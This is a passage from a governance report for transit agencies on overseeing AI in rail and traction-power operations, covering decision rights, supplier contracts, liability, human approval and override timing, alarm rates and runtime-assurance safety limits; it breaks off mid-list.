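An agency should write down who makes each decision, whatever committees it has. In a hypothetical example, software trims the traction power supply on a quiet line while a conventional controller holds a minimum voltage. The software's authority level is "act alone within limits".

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the system | Head of traction power, as its sponsor | Has to state what the software may command and what happens without it |
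| Review safety | Chief safety officer | Consults the joint safety committee |
| Review security | CISO | Covers the supplier's remote access as well as the software |
| Approve the authority level | Accountable executive | Only after both reviews, and in writing |
| Accept a new version | Change control board | Sends it back for approval if the commands or the model have changed |
| Suspend the AI at 3 a.m. | Power controller on duty | Needs nobody's permission |
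| Restart it | Sponsor and chief safety officer together | Only once they know why the controller suspended it |
| Report to the agency's board | Accountable executive | The chief safety officer may also report separately |

The controller needs clear authority to suspend the AI without first waking a manager, which takes time and makes people hesitate. Suspending this system unnecessarily does little harm, since the conventional control system takes over and the agency uses some extra electricity. The controller should be just as free to suspend cameras that have replaced platform staff, but the written procedure has to include sending someone to the platform.

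Restarting the AI should require more people than stopping it, because a tired controller may want to switch it back on when an alarm clears, even though the fault could return later.

The table also separates the person who proposes the system from the one who approves it. The head of traction power may have promised energy savings and would find it awkward to admit that the software needs tighter limits. The accountable executive has a similar conflict when reporting to the board on a system they approved, so the chief safety officer needs a separate route to the board. A useful board report would give the number of systems at each authority level, every suspension since the last meeting, and any overdue review.

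### A named sponsor

Jalali, the CISO of AC Transit in California's East Bay and chair of APTA's AI subcommittee, recommends that every AI agent have a "named human sponsor". When an agent chains actions across several systems, nobody has specified the whole sequence, so each department can plausibly say that the result wasn't its decision. In one of Jalali's scenarios, a maintenance tool flags a worn component and automatically issues a purchase order large enough to require approval. The maintenance department didn't place the order, the purchasing department never saw it, and the supplier manages the software.

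A named sponsor gives the agency someone to ask about the system, but is of little use without the power to change anything. The sponsor should be a manager in the department that uses the system, with the authority to suspend it and a budget for checking its performance. There should also be a deputy, and the agency has to name a successor when the sponsor changes jobs. Otherwise, the role could end up only determining in advance who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

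Jalali also suggests asking whether an agency can halt an agent in under an hour. An hour may be acceptable for software that drafts purchase orders but is much too long for software that controls trains or power. The presentation promotes Jalali's book on AI governance and contains no evidence that sponsors reduce incidents. However, appointing a sponsor costs little and fits well with the way agencies already name one executive to answer for safety.

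### What published AI policies cover

The AI policies that transit bodies have published mostly cover office work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Whalley, Depledge and Alloway, 2024) sets out the rules for staff at Transport for Greater Manchester and the region's combined authority. Employees have to tell an information governance team what they want to use an AI tool for, what they will enter and where the output will go. A task group then approves or rejects the request. Anyone who uses generative AI, for example to write a briefing, is accountable for the accuracy of its output. The rules don't cover AI that acts by itself: "Automatic decision making will be part of a separate policy."

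Gold Coast Transit District, a small agency in California, is more cautious. In *Cybersecurity and AI Use Policy*, McClain (2026) told the agency's board in March 2026 that it had not yet approved any AI platform. Under the proposed rules, staff may not put sensitive data into unapproved platforms, and "all AI-assisted content requires human review". This rule is sensible for a letter, which can wait for review, but hard to apply to a command that holds a train, because the command isn't "content" in the ordinary sense and may take effect within a second.

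The *Draft AI Policy* (2026) of the Transportation Authority of Marin (TAM), north of San Francisco, also began with office uses. Staff described AI's potential for gathering and summarising data when they asked the board to approve the policy.

APTA, the transit industry's association, released a *Policy and Governance Needs* brief with its AI primer, covering AI policy frameworks, compliance risks, data ownership and changes in state and federal legislation. Art Guzzetti, an APTA vice president, summarises the themes of APTA's briefs in the Eno Center for Transportation's *AI and AV are the New Drivers* (2026) and calls for clearly defined roles for data ownership, stewardship and custodianship. An agency needs equally clear roles for issuing commands, because the department that owns the data from a switch motor may not be the one that decides when to move the switch.

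USDOT (2026) has a principle that transit agencies could borrow, although the policy binds only the department itself. The amount of oversight rises with how often people use an AI system, how long its use lasts and how much effect it has. An agency could add a short operational clause such as this one:

> No AI system may send a command to operating equipment unless the inventory lists that command and the accountable executive has approved its authority level. The controller on duty may suspend any AI system at any time. Nobody may restart it until its sponsor and the chief safety officer agree.

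### What the unions want

Transport unions generally accept new technology that helps their members, but they want a say before it arrives. TCU (2025), an American rail union, wants employers to disclose AI systems before introducing them, so that unions can bargain over their use and scope. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also calls for worker input during research and development.

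The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department has the most detailed position. Its *Transportation Labor Calls for Worker Protections* (2024) asks regulators to include labour in testing, refuse safety waivers for unproven technology, and require regular manual practice of regulated tasks. It also calls for job guarantees.

The best example from the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO comes from the freight railway BNSF, where planning software sets switches and signals across most of the network without a dispatcher's prior authorisation. In March 2024, dispatchers reported that their display was showing an old switch position from archived data, so a dispatcher had set a route using false information. The Department says this could have caused a collision, but doesn't discuss whether the interlocking would have prevented one. It adds that no federal rule requires anyone to test or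 certify such software before live use. The case is good evidence for involving dispatchers, because they reported the error, but weaker evidence about AI, since old data on a screen is an ordinary software fault.

The Transport Workers Union (TWU) takes a harder line on staffing. Its *Our Campaign Update* argues for a mandatory operator on board every transit vehicle, however automated, which would rule out unattended metros. The union's president, John Samuelsen, makes a more persuasive argument in Eno Center for Transportation's *Humans Are the Essential Piece of Transportation Safety*. He writes that workers need to be able to "oversee, override, and control" new technology because safety depends on redundancy. He cites the 2009 Washington metro crash, in which nine people died after the automatic system failed to detect a stopped train. The crash did not involve AI, but it shows that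 conventional safety equipment can fail too.

In Britain, the rail union RMT plans to seek agreements that enshrine human accountability for management decisions, according to *An industrial strategy is needed to deal with the rise of AI*, a report in the *Morning Star* newspaper. Delegates tied 36 to 36 on the motion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

An agency can meet some of these demands at little cost, such as by telling the unions about an AI system before buying it and letting dispatchers or mechanics take part in the trial. Job guarantees are a matter for bargaining, and an agency shouldn't treat them as a substitute for safety checks. However, staff who expect a tool to eliminate their jobs have little reason to report its mistakes candidly, so job security and safety are hard to separate entirely.

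### Agencies with no specialists

A rural operator with 50 buses may have no CISO, safety engineer or lawyer on staff. It can still divide the decisions between two or three people. The general manager can approve each system, the operations manager can sponsor it, and the dispatcher on duty can switch it off. Someone outside the operator should review any system that acts without human approval of each decision. A larger neighbouring agency or the state transport department, which already writes safety plans for some small operators, might help.

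Small agencies don't have to write their own documents either. The GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José founded in November 2023, had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. It offers a template AI policy, a governance handbook, and a fact sheet for describing an AI product. TAM used the coalition's resources for its policy. InnovateUS's *AI and Public Transportation* (2026) is a five-part staff training series on using AI as decision support in transit. APTA has companion briefs on staff capacity and on procuring, piloting and monitoring AI.

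Templates written for public agencies in general will probably need an operational clause like the one above. The agency also needs basic security. In *The Changing Face of Digital Risk in Transit*, Muhumuza (2026), who manages cybersecurity risk at Washington's transit authority, suggests that small agencies begin by identifying the systems critical to operations, reviewing suppliers' access, keeping offline backups and deciding who does what in an incident.

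The simplest protection is to give AI less authority. An agency that can't check a supplier's model can still use it to inform or recommend, as long as staff have time to disagree. Gold Coast's decision to wait before approving any platform is also reasonable, especially if its dispatchers already manage well without one.

### What to put in supplier contracts

A dispatcher who has the authority to switch off an AI feature can do so only if the product allows it. Many of the controls an agency needs therefore have to be written into the contract, preferably before the agency pays for anything. CISA and its partners list terms to seek from operational technology (OT) suppliers.

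The first term is disclosure of embedded AI. The supplier should describe in writing every function that uses a learned model, including functions that are switched off. The Greater London Authority has a similar principle for new technology in the city, asking for clarity about extra functions, even unused ones, and how they could be used later. This would cover a station camera bought for security that could also detect people on the track.

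The contract should also require a list of components. A standard software bill of materials may not describe the AI model, so the agency should ask separately for the model's version, who trained it and where it runs. CISA and its partners point to work by a G7 group on what else a bill of materials for AI could contain. Muhumuza recommends asking how the supplier monitors its subcontractors and when support for the product will end. The end date for support matters a great deal in transit because the equipment may outlast the company that trained the model.

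A transit agency needs notice of model changes, which the joint guidance's list omits. With a cloud product, the supplier can replace the model overnight. The contract could require 30 days' notice, the supplier's test results, and a right to stay on the old version while the agency decides whether to approve the new one. Urgent security fixes will need a shorter notice period.

Under guidance from CISA and its partners, a supplier that finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers. This goes beyond ordinary security notices. For example, if one railway discovers that a maintenance model misses failures in a certain type of switch motor, every other railway with that motor needs to know. The guidance sets no deadline, but for AI that can send commands, a same-day call to the control centre would be reasonable. Suppliers may worry that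 a warning will be used against them in court, so the contract could state that giving notice is not an admission of fault.

Limits on how suppliers use agency data are harder to enforce once the data has been used. Suppliers often want customers' data to improve their models. CISA and its partners recommend a data policy that covers where the data is stored and how it is transmitted and encrypted. They also warn that a model trained on operational measurements may retain information from them for longer. Deleting the original files when the contract ends might not remove that information, so the agency has to decide what the supplier may train on before training starts. It might allow door-motor readings but refuse network and logic diagrams, which are highly valuable to attackers.

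The agency should also ask whether the product works without the supplier's cloud. Muhumuza cites a 2022 cyberattack on an IT provider that disrupted software used by Danish rail operators and temporarily interrupted service. An attack on a supplier can therefore stop trains even when the agency's own network is intact. If the supplier can't run the AI on the agency's premises, the contract should list the functions that continue without a connection. Staff can check the list by disconnecting the system before they accept it.

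The agency needs the right to disable any AI feature at any time, without the supplier's help and without losing the warranty or support for the rest of the product. A supplier may reasonably say that its promised savings don't apply while the AI is off. But it shouldn't be able to charge a penalty, because a manager who knows about the penalty may pressure the controller to leave the AI running.

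Payment terms can create similar pressure. Sacramento's transit district, SacRT, has a revenue-sharing contract with the private firms behind its AI bus cameras (SacRT, 2026). The cameras have identified 35,000 parking violations and returned $800,000 to the district, or about $23 per violation. A supplier whose income depends on the number of violations has a financial reason to prefer false alarms to missed cases. Similarly, a traction-power supplier that earns a share of energy savings could have a reason to choose aggressive settings, and the consequences would be worse. Agencies with such contracts should have someone with no stake in the revenue check the errors.

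Large agencies can negotiate most of these terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can improve its bargaining position by buying jointly with other agencies. The GovAI Coalition's members have shared more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) also gives local governments guidance on buying AI.

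### Where liability stays unclear

Echols asks whether the supplier, the engineer or the AI is accountable when something goes wrong. The AI can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so the question is how to divide responsibility among people and organisations.

Suppose a supplier updates a maintenance model, and the new version recommends postponing the inspection of a switch. A technician approves, the switch fails, and a train derails. An injured passenger could blame the supplier for the model, the technician for the approval, or the agency for relying on forecasts it hadn't checked. The supplier will say its product only gave advice, and the agency will say nobody told it about the update. CISA and its partners recommend clear roles partly to avoid this confusion. They say humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety but don't specify which people.

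A contract can divide the cost of an accident between the agency and the supplier, but it doesn't bind passengers, who never signed it. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly the fees paid, which on a $100,000 contract would cover very little of the cost of a derailment. The agency should try to raise the cap for injuries and find out whether its own insurance excludes losses caused by AI.

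Human review makes the division of responsibility less clear. Passenger Transport's *The Future Is Here* (2026) reports on a conference panel where executives from transit suppliers and contractors largely agreed that AI needs human oversight. This is good advice, but it also lets a supplier argue in its defence that the agency's employee made the final decision. That defence should be weaker if the supplier's screen showed the employee a single recommendation without reasons and allowed ten seconds to respond.

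Naming an accountable executive or a sponsor doesn't settle who owes damages to a passenger, because responsibility for the safety plan is separate from that liability. Liability after an accident will depend largely on which version of the model was running, what it recommended and what the employee could see. The supplier may hold most of those records, so the contract should require it to preserve them and give them to investigators.

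## Human approval and override

A controller with full authority to stop an AI system may still be unable to stop it in time. The controller may not notice the error, may not understand it, or may work out the right response only after the train has passed. An agency that relies on people to catch mistakes needs to check, for each command, that they can catch them in time.

### Approval, supervision and override

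Human approval (often called "human in the loop") means that a person must agree to a command the AI prepares before it is carried out. Human supervision ("human on the loop") means that the AI acts while a person watches and can override it. An override cancels or replaces one decision, or removes the AI from control altogether.

These arrangements differ most when nobody responds. If a controller is on the phone to the fire brigade, a system that waits for approval does nothing, while a system that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Which is safer depends on the command, so the agency should decide for each one what happens if the controller never answers. For example, the system should stop a train for a person on the track without waiting for approval, but it should not release the train afterwards until a controller approves.

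Some control rooms already use AI that leaves every decision to staff. DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's rail network, has introduced a dispatching assistant in four busy regions, including the area around Frankfurt. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the assistant combines mathematical optimisation, heuristics and machine learning, and every minute it recommends ways to resolve conflicts between trains. The dispatcher or service controller makes the final decision and does the safety check. If every update brought a new proposal that took 30 seconds to check, a dispatcher would spend half the shift checking. Many updates presumably repeat earlier advice, but proposals are likely to change fastest during a major disruption, when dispatchers have the least time to read them.

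A driver makes fewer decisions than a controller but has less time for each. After a 2009 collision, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded that the console on Washington's oldest metro cars had separate controls for stopping automatic driving, applying the emergency brake and cutting out automatic train protection (ATP). AI on a vehicle needs the same separation, so that a driver who distrusts the driving software can turn it off without losing the ATP that keeps trains apart.

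On an unattended metro, the person who overrides the system usually sits in the control centre and depends on the communications link to the train. Bus drivers have the simplest override, because they can decline a bad instruction, such as a diversion under a low bridge.

Human approval fails as a safeguard if the approver agrees without checking the AI's decision, or can check it only against information the AI displays. Supervision fails when the supervisor's attention drifts after hours without an error, or when the damage happens faster than anyone can react. An override fails if its signal has to pass through the server that has frozen.

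### The time budget

Human control works only if the person can finish responding before the harm occurs:

> time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + equipment delay < time to harm

Equipment delay is the time between the person's action and its physical effect, for example while the brakes build up force.

A train at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. At 1.3 m/s², that is 16.7² ÷ (2 × 1.3), or about 107 metres. Each second before the brakes take hold adds another 16.7 metres. If wet rails cut the braking rate to 1.0 m/s², the train needs 139 metres even without any delay.

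Suppose someone falls onto the track 250 metres ahead. Braking takes 107 metres, which leaves 143 metres, or 8.6 seconds, before braking must begin. The times below are illustrative assumptions, which an agency should replace with its own measurements.

| Step | Driver sees the person | Controller checks a camera alert, then radios the driver | Camera system requests the brakes directly |
|---|---|---|---|
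| Detect | 1 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| Understand | 1 s | 6 s | – |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 2 s | – |
| Act | 0.5 s | 8 s | – |
| Equipment delay | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Total delay | 4 s | 22 s | 3 s |
| Distance to stop | 174 m | 474 m | 157 m |

The driver and the direct request both stop the train in time. Stopping it through the controller takes nearly twice the available distance, and would still be too late even if every step took half as long. These distances are the reason for letting a platform camera system stop a train without approval.

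The driver's success depends on seeing far enough ahead. If a curve hides the person until the train is 150 metres away, the same four-second response leads to an impact at about 28 km/h. Responding one second later raises the impact speed to about 37 km/h. A train braking at a constant rate loses half its speed in the last quarter of its stopping distance, so a short delay in braking has a large effect on impact speed.

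A power fault can leave much more time to respond, but the response can still come too late. Suppose an insulator under the live rail begins to arc in a tunnel, and smoke will reach a nearby train in ten minutes. AI that monitors the current raises a warning after one minute. The power controller takes two minutes to compare the warning with the SCADA readings and call the driver, and another minute to decide. Moving the train clear takes three minutes, and the breakers then open within seconds. The whole response takes about seven minutes, leaving three to spare. If the controller is busy with another incident and reads the warning four minutes late, the smoke reaches the train before it is clear.

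The order of the actions matters too, because cutting the power first would leave the train in the smoke. In January 2015, a Washington metro train with about 380 passengers stopped in heavy smoke in a tunnel, according to the NTSB's *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016). The operator told the control centre that the train was filling with smoke and needed to return to the station.

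Human approval can work for slow faults like the one in this example, but somebody has to see the warning. An unread warning should go to a second person after a set time, perhaps 60 seconds.

### The Fort Totten collision

The 2009 collision near Washington's Fort Totten station, in which nine people died, shows how little a supervising driver can do without enough time to intervene. The equipment was conventional, but the driver had the same role as someone supervising an AI system.

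On 22 June, a train stopped on a section of track where the track circuit had missed almost every train for five days, so the automatic control system treated the section as empty. A second train, running in automatic mode, had halted behind the first. At 4:57:20 p.m., the system began sending the second train a speed command of 55 mph (89 km/h). The second train accelerated and hit the first less than 50 seconds later.

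Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in, so the driver had tried to stop. To learn how far ahead she could have seen, they placed similar trains on the same curve. Part of the stopped train was visible from 1,180 feet (360 metres), but its whole rear end was visible only from 470 feet (143 metres). The NTSB calculated that her train would still have hit at about 24 mph if she had braked immediately at 470 feet, and at about 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later. The damage to the cars indicated that it actually hit at about 49 mph.

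The first two figures give a speed of about 55 mph and a stopping distance of roughly 580 feet, so the train was already too close to stop in time when the stopped train came fully into view. By the same rough calculation, the driver could have prevented the collision by braking within about seven seconds of the stopped train coming partly into view.

She would have needed those seconds to understand what she was seeing. Trains on the line often stopped and restarted behind one another during rush hour, and she had probably come to trust the system to keep them apart. The NTSB reasons that she had no cause to act until she could recognise that the train ahead was stationary and the automatic system had failed to brake. It cites research in which people tended to miss failures in automation that was usually reliable.

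The control centre was also poorly placed to respond to a fault. Its information system produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and the icon for a faulty circuit could return to normal without anyone acknowledging the alarm. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and found it unclear what they were supposed to do about an alarm.

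Telling drivers to be more vigilant would not have fixed this, because the driver, who was the last safeguard, had no instrument to detect the failure, and the controllers' display did not show the evidence of it.

### Alarm arithmetic for New York's track-intrusion pilot

New York's subway could face a similar alarm problem. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) wants to test AI that detects people, animals and objects on the track at one underground station and one elevated station. The two-year test would cost $10 million to $50 million, according to Route Fifty's *New York MTA seeks AI subway ‘track intrusion’ tech* (2026). Train operators, station staff and the control centre would receive alerts. The MTA also wants the system to recognise warning signs, such as erratic movement or someone leaning over the track. It aimed to award a contract by the end of 2026, and OKDiario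 reported that it was reviewing suppliers' qualifications after a 29 June deadline.

It is easier to show that a system can detect a person than that a railway can manage the resulting alarms. The MTA tried lasers, thermal cameras, microwave scanners and video analysis at two Manhattan stations between 2014 and 2019. Jamie Torres-Springer, who runs its construction division, told reporters that the technology identified intrusions, but not precisely enough for the MTA to manage its response. He expects newer AI to do much better. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA, 2021) reported that a platform detector in Los Angeles also appeared capable of alerting staff and safety systems to an intrusion.

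People rarely enter the track at any one station. The MTA counted 1,297 unauthorised entries across 472 stations in 2025, or about one per station every 133 days. A detector at one station that caught 95% of them would give one real alarm about every 140 days. If it also gave one false alarm a day, staff would see about 140 false alarms for each real one.

| False alarms at each station | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per day at all 472 stations |
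|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.7% | 472 |
| One a month | 18% | 16 |
| One a year | 72% | 1.3 |

In every row, the network would have about 3.4 real alarms a day, and the detectors would miss about 65 entries a year. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events in this way. A supplier's claim of "95% accuracy" gives operators almost no information about how often staff will find someone on the track when the alarm sounds.

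The MTA's definition of an unauthorised entry includes tunnels, so not all of the 1,297 people went onto the track from a platform, and real platform alarms would be even rarer than the average. At a station with ten times the average number of entries, 69% of alarms would be real if there were one false alarm a month. This is a good reason to start at the stations with the most intrusions. Alerts for leaning or erratic movement would add many more alarms, and it will often be impossible to tell whether they prevented anything.

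A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, since missing a person is far worse than stopping a train unnecessarily. But the delays add up. If staff took two minutes to check the video and release the train, one false alarm a month at each station would cause about half an hour of stopped trains a day across the network, and one a day at each station would cause nearly 16 hours.

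Checks can also take longer than two minutes. Birds or debris sometimes trigger the detectors on Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, and workers then have to inspect the area before service resumes. Celeste Kirkland, safety director of the union local that represents New York's subway workers, asked how the MTA would handle false positives in a system full of rats. However, Route Fifty also reports that people or debris on the tracks caused about 6% of subway delays in 2025.

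One way to reduce the conflict is to let the detector stop a train by itself but require a controller to look at the video before releasing it. The human check then delays the release without increasing the stopping distance. This works only if false alarms are rare enough for controllers to keep checking carefully. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a controller may release a train out of habit when someone is on the track, which could kill them. The agency should therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate before the pilot begins and let the detector stop trains only once it meets that rate.

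### Evidence on over-reliance and skill loss

CISA and its partners warn that people who work with automation can trust it too much and can lose the skills they need when it fails. The evidence from railways is more mixed.

The most relevant older experiment tested Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which British signallers have used for decades. ARS compares trains with the timetable, sets their routes and resolves conflicts between them using fixed algorithms. For *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson recruited six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience. Each worked three 30-minute sessions on a simulator, one with ARS, one with a simpler system that repeats preset routes, and one setting every route by hand. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two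 minutes on a nine-point scale.

| | ARS | Preset routes | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance score | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |

Signallers scored highest and had the lowest workload with ARS, even during the disruption. But their workload also rose most steeply with ARS, roughly doubling when the platform closed. They had spent an average of 365 seconds sitting back and watching the screens, compared with 22 when working by hand, and then suddenly had to route trains around the closure themselves. The preset routes brought most of the improvement in performance with a much simpler system, and the difference in score between the two automated systems was not statistically significant.

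The experiment has limits that matter for AI. It involved only six people, and the disruption was deliberately simple, with few phone calls and no need to apply special safety rules. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness (how well people know what is happening around them), because no validated measure existed for signalling. A 90-minute session also can't show what happens to skills over several years.

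They cite a separate, less encouraging study in which software that predicted conflicts between aircraft improved experienced air-traffic controllers' performance only when it caught every conflict. A learned model in a control room will rarely be that reliable.

Newer European work suggests that automation can also move work from one person to another. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, studied the move to trains that drive themselves with a driver still in the cab. In a Dutch simulation with drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers, workload rose for both kinds of controller, which an agency measuring only the drivers' workload would have missed. The controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit the existing traffic-management software and procedures.

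The same project examined drivers' tasks on a Swedish line and concluded that drivers would do more monitoring and experience more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. This is a reasonable prediction based on task analysis and earlier literature, not a measurement. Dressler and colleagues recommend assessing the readiness of the staff and the organisation as well as that of the technology.

AI4REALNET, a European Union project, is developing AI for the people who run railways, electricity grids and air traffic. It considers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. The summary gives no results from trials with human operators, so it does not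 show how well human supervision works.

The project's railway simulations use the Flatland simulator. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in the same simulator of decision support for major disruptions, which dispatchers still mostly resolve by hand under time pressure. A person supervises the method, which uses short-term track reservations and no machine learning. Agencies should consider this kind of tool as well, because a dispatcher can more easily trace a recommendation back to a rule than to a learned model.

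Outside transport, people also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment in which 234 participants completed tasks with help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Participants were right only 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI. They estimated that it had answered about 5.8 out of 10 questions correctly. Training that only warns staff about AI errors could make them more likely to ignore good advice.

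A control-room experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), found that participants who followed the AI's recommendations more closely also had better situation awareness. They still tended to see the AI as extra work. This is only a correlation, and people who already understood the situation may have found the advice easier to accept.

It is hard to know how far such results apply to dispatchers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field's dependence on lay people and paid online participants. An experienced dispatcher has more knowledge for spotting a bad recommendation, but also sees the same tool work correctly thousands of times.

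An agency can use drills to test whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes giving users deliberately flawed AI output and seeing whether they notice. The paper also outlines an experiment that could show whether such drills reduce over-reliance. A transit agency should run them on a training simulator, because a planted error in a live control room could cause an accident. The drills should include good recommendations too, so that staff can't pass by rejecting everything.

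### What an override needs

A working override needs five things:

1. A visible AI state. The controller should be able to see at a glance whether the AI is on, what it may command, what it is about to do and how old its data is. A fault indication should stay on the screen until someone acknowledges it, unlike the icons in Washington.
2. A reason for the advice. "Hold train 12: smoke alarm at the next station" lets a dispatcher check the claim, while "Hold train 12 (confidence 87%)" doesn't.
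3. A control that works when the AI does not. The off switch should have its own path to the equipment, without relying on the AI's server, its screen or the supplier's cloud.
4. Authority to use it without penalty. Managers shouldn't discipline a controller for an honest override that turns out to be unnecessary, or charge the resulting delay to that person's performance record.
5. Current manual skill. Someone who hasn't set a route by hand for two years may be able to switch off the AI but not run the junction afterwards.

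The reason is the hardest item to get from a learned model. CISA and its partners encourage operators to ask for explainable AI, but consider it an open question whether current techniques are good enough for OT. An explanation can also sound convincing and be wrong, so it is safer to show the main inputs and let staff compare them with an independent source. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as voltage and temperature, and against their own senses. A power controller who doubts a warning of arcing could call a driver or look at a camera.

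An off switch also has to keep the AI off. If a tool recalculates every minute, it might reissue a bad command 60 seconds after a dispatcher cancels it. A cancelled command should therefore stay cancelled until the dispatcher releases it or conditions change and the reason is displayed on screen. Staff should test the switch while the AI is frozen, overloaded and disconnected, because a test on a healthy system shows little about whether the switch will work during a failure.

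A promise of no penalty doesn't let staff ignore the automation whenever they like. The driver of the train that stopped ahead at Fort Totten had repeatedly driven by hand, against the rules, because he doubted the automatic system would stop the train properly at stations. He argued that drivers had final responsibility for their passengers' safety. The NTSB replied that such a provision covers unusual circumstances when following a rule would create a risk, and that he had offered no evidence of such a risk.

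His choice played a part in the accident because he was driving well below the permitted speed, and his train stopped entirely within the section that couldn't detect it. The NTSB adds that congestion could have slowed a train in automatic mode just as much, and nobody could have expected him to foresee the result. Still, an override changes how the rest of the railway behaves, so other staff need to know about it.

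Agencies should ask for a short report after each override, to learn from it rather than to assign blame. If one driver keeps turning off a system, that driver may have misunderstood it, but if ten drivers do, the system probably has a fault. Agencies should also look into a lack of overrides, because it may mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking its decisions.

Maintaining manual skills takes the most staff time. The simulator results with ARS suggest that staff have to take over suddenly, when the situation is most complicated, so they need to be able to work manually under pressure. Agencies can combine regular manual shifts on quiet lines with drills in running service without the AI.

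### Whether people are the bottleneck

CISA and its partners prefer human approval because they expect operators to bring knowledge of the context, catch errors, stay in practice for emergencies and come to trust a system whose decisions they take part in. These reasons are plausible but, like the rest of the guidance, they are based on expert judgement.

Ankur Saini, a technology chief for several units of the US Department of Transportation, argued in May 2026 that AI sometimes has to act without human involvement. One unit, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, oversees trucking and bus companies and handles about 500,000 inspections a year. It believes many fraudulent companies escape scrutiny. Saini wants AI agents to request documents and take over other low-risk tasks. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers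 taking humans out of the AI loop*.

Officials at other agencies disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her organisation would never remove people from the process, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said her agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. Saini's position was narrower than the quotation implies, since he accepted that the government has to explain its decisions and suggested handing over only "benign decisions" to AI.

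Saini was discussing inspection paperwork, where an official can withdraw a mistaken request for documents the next day. His argument doesn't extend to train control commands that can't be undone, such as restoring power beside a track worker, but it does apply to much of a transit agency's routine work. If a maintenance model proposes 300 extra inspections a week, a manager who has to approve each one will either hold up the work or stop reading the proposals. Approval then adds delay without adding safety, and it is better to let the model schedule inspections within a fixed budget.

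Human approval for restoring traction power is meant to cause a delay, so that someone can confirm the crew has left the track. This may take five minutes, but the delay is much less serious than a death. An agency that finds the check too slow should keep the human approval and improve how crews report that they are clear.

When someone is on the track, human approval takes too long, and more staff or better training would not make it fast enough. The agency has to rely on automatic braking within fixed limits, and on barriers or platform doors that keep people off the track.

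Approval can also be required only in certain situations. CISA and its partners suggest adding points at which a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from another sensor. Software that trims traction power could normally act alone but need the controller's approval before continuing if the voltage approached its minimum or a train stopped unexpectedly in a tunnel. The controller would then have a handful of real decisions per shift instead of hundreds of routine ones. This arrangement depends on the trigger, which should come from conventional equipment because a model that misreads a situation may also fail to flag it for approval.

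In a European survey of 519 people, Dressler and colleagues found strong acceptance of automatic trains with staff on board but much lower acceptance of trains without them. Respondents worried about safety, reliability, cybersecurity and the absence of staff. Agencies in the European Union may have to provide human oversight regardless of passengers' preferences, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems.

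Where the law lets an agency decide whether a person must approve the AI's proposals, the agency should review its approval records before removing that step. It should count how often staff changed a proposal and how often the change was an improvement, and assess what would have happened without the change. If dispatchers corrected 20 of 5,000 bus assignments and the worst uncorrected error would have made a passenger late, the approval step is probably not worth keeping. A single correction that kept a train out of a smoke-filled tunnel would be a strong reason to keep it.

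## Technical limits and fallback

Some AI commands take effect before a person can check them, so an agency needs equipment that automatically blocks dangerous ones. In the basic arrangement, the AI proposes a command, a conventional controller compares it with fixed bounds, and only a command within those bounds reaches the switch, breaker or brake. Engineers build and verify this independent safety limit separately from the AI, and it works the same way whether the AI is right, wrong or under an intruder's control.

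### Checking each command

An interlocking already does this for routes. According to *Why does it fail?* (2026), engineers have to prove that an interlocking shows a green signal into a route only when the route is safe for a train. They combine this condition with a description of the track layout and a model of the interlocking's logic, then check the result mathematically. The proof doesn't depend on who requested the route, so it still holds if the agency adds an AI dispatcher.

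Rejecting an AI's request is enough when a train is waiting at a red signal. A moving train also needs a backup that can take control, because it may crash if the equipment does nothing. Aircraft have the same problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS, which predicts collisions with the ground, then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up.

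Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. A primary controller, which can be a person or an AI, normally runs the system. A monitor watches for approaching danger, and a simpler backup controller takes over when necessary. In the version known as Simplex, control switches completely from one controller to the other. The switching rule has four steps, which the system repeats many times:

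1. Read the current state and the command the primary controller wants.
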